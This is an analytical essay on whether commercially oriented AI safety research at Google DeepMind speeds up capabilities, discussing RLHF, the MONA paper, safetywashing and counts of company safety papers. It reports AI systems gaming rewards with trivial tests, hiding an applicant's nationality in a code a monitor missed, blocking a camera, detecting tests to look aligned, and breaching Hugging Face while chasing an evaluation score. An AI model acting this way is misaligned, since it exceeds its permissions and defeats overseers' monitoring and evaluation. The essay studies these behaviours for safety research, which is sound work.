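Even a full record of a safety team's recommendations could overstate its influence. If the team makes 20 recommendations in a year and managers accept 18, but would have taken 16 of those steps anyway, the team changed two decisions. If it also held back five proposals that it expected managers to reject, its 90% success rate mostly reflects its skill at predicting what they will accept. A strategy built on common ground makes this problem especially likely, because it steers the team towards requests that nobody minds.

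When safety and commercial interests point the same way, the company would make the same decision whether or not the safety team had influence. The most informative case would therefore be one in which safety advice clearly hurt the product, such as by delaying a launch or slowing a model, and the company followed it because the team persuaded it to. Shah and Farquhar describe no such case in the summary or the hiring post. That is only weak evidence that the team lacks influence, since companies seldom publicise launches they decided against.

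Other companies have made costly decisions for different reasons. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI paused its model training after a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an autonomous attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the pause. This was the kind of unmanaged crisis that Nanda hopes to avoid, and it quickly changed what OpenAI did.

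Anthropic temporarily changed its pace of development too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but the field needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic said some of its senior leaders and many employees had recently signed a letter calling for greater coordination on pacing. Leaders who already want to slow down may not need a safety team to persuade them.

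## Does this work speed up capabilities or neglect catastrophic risks?

Safety work that makes a model easier to sell may also bring more powerful models sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them. Some people in the AI safety community therefore object to research that improves the product. Others worry that safety researchers who work on the product will focus on its visible, present-day faults and neglect catastrophic risks.

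Nanda largely rejects the objection about speeding up capabilities. He told 80,000 Hours that safety research aims to produce models that do what people want, which is bound to be commercially useful. He went further in his notes for the interview, writing that safety work that doesn't advance capabilities at all is probably bad safety work. He again makes an exception for evaluations.

This claim blurs the distinction between making a model more useful and making it more capable. Capabilities are what a model can do, whether or not it does what people want. The probes that detect cyber-attack requests make Gemini safer to offer to the public without changing its capabilities. Nanda's reasoning shows only that good safety work tends to be useful. Critics can accept that and still worry, because a useful product earns money that the company can spend on training stronger models. 80,000 Hours'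 career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) describes this indirect effect. In the 2024 revision, the organisation judged that making models larger speeds up progress most. It thought fine-tuning and other work after pretraining contributed less directly, but led to better products and so to more investment.

### What the differential test requires

Nanda's test is whether a piece of work makes differential safety progress, meaning that it advances safety more than it advances general capabilities. He doesn't mind if capabilities advance too, and thinks work that advanced both a lot "might be excellent".

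Applying the test requires putting both effects in the same units. Suppose a technique directly lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, but its commercial success brings dangerous AI a week closer. The technique reduces risk overall only if losing that week of preparation raises the chance by less than 0.1 points, and nobody knows how much a lost week raises it.

Researchers also have to estimate what would have happened without them. If the company would have built the same technique six months later, they are responsible only for how those six months affect safety and capabilities. So a safety team that defends its work by saying the company would have done it anyway also gives up most of the credit for the safety benefits.

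### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most thoroughly argued precedent is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, as a step towards supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

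Christiano (2023) argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF research had been worthwhile. He wrote that researchers learn how a simple method fails by building it, and that much of the same machinery is used in more ambitious methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He thought RLHF had added little to AI companies' revenue so far, because training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well. He also doubted that holding RLHF back would have gained much time. He thought companies would have underestimated their models for longer and then invested more abruptly, and he expected most effective safety work to happen once researchers had models close to the dangerous ones.

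Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano posted, strongly disagreed. He saw RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he estimated that it led to around $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. He didn't think others had been about to develop the method, since the only other capabilities-focused lab he knew had implemented it was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved.

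Habryka's and Christiano's estimates were closer than they first seemed. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that, and guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka thought the true effect was larger, because money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment. In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI, including early language-model training, had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, or a few days.

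Habryka and Christiano also looked for natural experiments. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which he considered "economically unviable". Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, but this was an outsider's guess. OpenAI had also released two similar models, and only the later one used RLHF. Christiano called the difference between them modest, though other commenters noted that OpenAI might have changed the training data as well.

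Neither man estimated how much RLHF had reduced risk, so even an agreed number of days lost would not show whether the work was worthwhile. The organization 80,000 Hours guesses in its career guide that much alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it speeds up the field, but adds that people disagree sharply about which research does. RLHF's history does suggest that a single safety technique speeds up capabilities by days or weeks rather than years, even when it becomes central to a hugely successful product. Most of what Nanda and Shah recommend is much smaller than RLHF. Christiano also said that researchers should be able to explain which important failure their work addresses, which is easier to apply than the differential test, because progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment.

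### MONA, and two meanings of performance

Sometimes it isn't even clear whether a safety method makes a model perform better or worse. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Shah as senior author, describes a method meant to prevent reward hacking that takes more than one step. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for the rewards that follow it. At each step, the model learns to maximise

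reward now + expected later rewards

so it learned to write tests that almost any code would pass. MONA drops the later rewards and substitutes a forecast:

reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer, a person or another AI model, judges how useful the step is likely to be for the rest of the task, without seeing how the task turns out.

Suppose an overseer gives the model 0.8 for writing thorough tests, and its code then passes half the time, earning another 0.5 on average. Trivial tests earn 0.6, but the code always passes and earns 1. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 1.3 for thorough tests and 1.6 for trivial ones, so it reinforces the trivial tests. MONA uses only the overseer's scores for the tests, so it reinforces the thorough ones. If the overseer couldn't tell the tests apart and gave both 0.7, the model would still have no incentive to prefer the trivial tests.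 This is MONA's main attraction, since most remedies for reward hacking require somebody to detect the hacking.

The model trained with MONA scored lower on the reward used in training but did much better on thorough tests held back from training. The results were similar in two other settings, where MONA prevented bad behavior that ordinary training produced. With ordinary training, a model that reviewed loan applications learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its notes, using a code that a monitor missed. An agent in a simple grid world learned to block a camera so that it could score twice.

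MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as flattering the user, and multi-step tricks can return if the overseer's approval depends on real outcomes. It may also reduce performance, because a model cannot learn an effective strategy that its overseer would not approve. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, which played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder. The researchers advised against training the models of early 2025 with MONA because those models posed limited danger.

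By December 2025 Shah was more optimistic. He guessed that MONA would improve the performance of current models, because an overseer can say which steps were good, while ordinary reinforcement learning has to infer this from the final result. MONA would also require far more human input. He acknowledged that this was speculation the paper had not tested.

MONA only partly fits Nanda's claim. In the coding experiment, safety and real performance improved together. In a game like Go, where the score is exactly what the designers want, MONA would probably just make the player weaker. The researchers developed it anyway, so that it would be ready if models became dangerous enough to justify the loss in performance. MONA has a clear path to use, but it may never make a product better.

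### When safety scores follow capabilities

Measurement could replace some of this guesswork, but common safety benchmarks have often been poor guides. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They gave each model a single capabilities score, using the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differed most, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capabilities score, where 100% means an identical order and 0% means no relationship.

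Models' scores on two benchmarks that researchers used for alignment correlated closely with their general capabilities. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public vote for the better of two answers. Capabilities tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so these benchmarks tracked capabilities about as closely as another capabilities test would. A company could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

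These figures come from comparing models rather than techniques, so they don't show that any particular safety method raised capabilities. Both benchmarks also measure how much people like a model's answers, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. But the method suggests a practical way to apply Nanda's test, by checking whether a technique raises a model's safety score above what its capabilities alone would predict.

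A capability can also improve a safety score by making the test unreliable. In 2025, Anthropic ran its usual misalignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and measured a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it detected one. Nanda explained in his talk that Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt describing a test with those on a prompt describing a real user. They then subtracted the difference while the model ran, to make it less likely to treat a prompt as a test. The measured rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction might have caused some of the bad behaviour, though Nanda's team doubts it.

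### Is pragmatic research the same as product work?

Nanda's team described its pragmatic approach in a December 2025 post. The post's leading example is the Sonnet 4.5 audit, which no customer had asked for and which made the model look worse just before launch. The team starts from what would help AGI go well, chooses a goal such as keeping models from recognising tests, and checks progress with a proxy task on current models. It distinguishes this from applied interpretability, which aims at a real present-day use, and denies changing direction to prove its worth to Google. The worry that product needs will distort research therefore applies much more to the applied work than to the rest of the team's programme.

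The team insisted on proxy tasks because of its own experience with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into separate concepts. It spent most of 2024 working on them. For the first half of that year it tried to make the tools reconstruct activations more accurately, and Nanda doesn't think he learned much. When the team tried the tools on practical tasks, it found them good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but worse than simple methods at detecting a concept the researchers already had in mind.

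Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, criticised the reasoning in the post. He thinks that asking how each project will pay off, and expecting results within ten years, steers people away from the deepest discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be used for. He also complained that a generation of safety researchers had acquired a "very marginalist mindset" and no longer even tried to solve misalignment. He later clarified that this complaint was not mainly about Nanda's team, whose approach he considered more principled than the work he had in mind.

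Shah answered that many people do believe a series of partial measures can greatly reduce the risk, and that most progress happens this way. Nanda agreed. He doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, and thinks searching for a radically new approach might achieve more or might waste a lot of time. Another commenter pointed out that open-ended curiosity had driven much of AI's progress, so basic science can speed up capabilities too.

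The disagreement depends on how alignment is likely to fail. If problems appear gradually, in models weak enough to study safely, partial measures can build on one another. If the decisive problems appear only in models that can already outwit their developers, researchers may need a theory that they cannot develop by fixing today's faults. Nanda's team accepts that some of the field should pursue basic science, and some of its members would give that more weight, but the team claims that too many interpretability researchers already work on basic science.

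Researchers can get better at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie. It could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic deception. Anthropic's misalignment tests failed in much the same way, since Sonnet 4.5 passed them by recognising that they were tests. The team recommends that researchers regularly look for ways their proxy could mislead them and replace it when it does. This is sensible, but somebody has to notice the problem, which will be hardest when the goal concerns models that don't exist yet.

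Product work is more prone to this kind of drift because colleagues choose the task. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that allies are valuable "even if what they want is not actually very safety relevant". That may be good advice for getting a first version installed, but winning those allies takes up the safety team's research time, and they may keep asking for improvements.

### What company safety papers study

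If commercial needs shape safety research, the effect might show in what companies publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorized 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
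| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking by models | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models, built for study | 1 |
| Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 |

The largest category has the most obvious commercial value, since it includes RLHF, which makes chatbots more helpful. It also includes debate and other methods meant for AI that people can no longer supervise unaided. Interpretability came second, although it had few commercial uses at the time. Its true share was probably higher, since Arthur Conmy of Nanda's team said the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability output. He was commenting on *IAPS* (2024), Stein-Perlman's LessWrong post sharing the study.

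Delaney and colleagues also considered whether companies had reasons, such as making their products more useful, to do more of each kind of research in future. They expected safety by design, interactions between AI systems, and deliberately misaligned models to remain neglected. Google DeepMind soon published work on the last of these in its MONA paper, which describes three experiments designed to produce misaligned behaviour that researchers could study. One paper doesn't refute the forecast, but it shows that a company's safety team can do such work despite weak commercial incentives.

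*Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem with categories, though its dataset is larger, with 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Its alignment category includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, so it could contain both a paper on making a chatbot more agreeable and one on preventing a future model from deceiving its developers.

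The count by Delaney and colleagues therefore shows a difference in emphasis between subjects. Showing drift would require comparable counts from different years. Papers are also a poor measure of product work, since a team that spends six months installing a monitor may publish nothing about it. The most direct evidence of a shift at Google DeepMind is still the safety team's own account of its turn towards production. The misuse probes and internal monitors it describes both address catastrophic risks, but a summary of finished work would not show any longer-term projects the team had set aside to make room for them.
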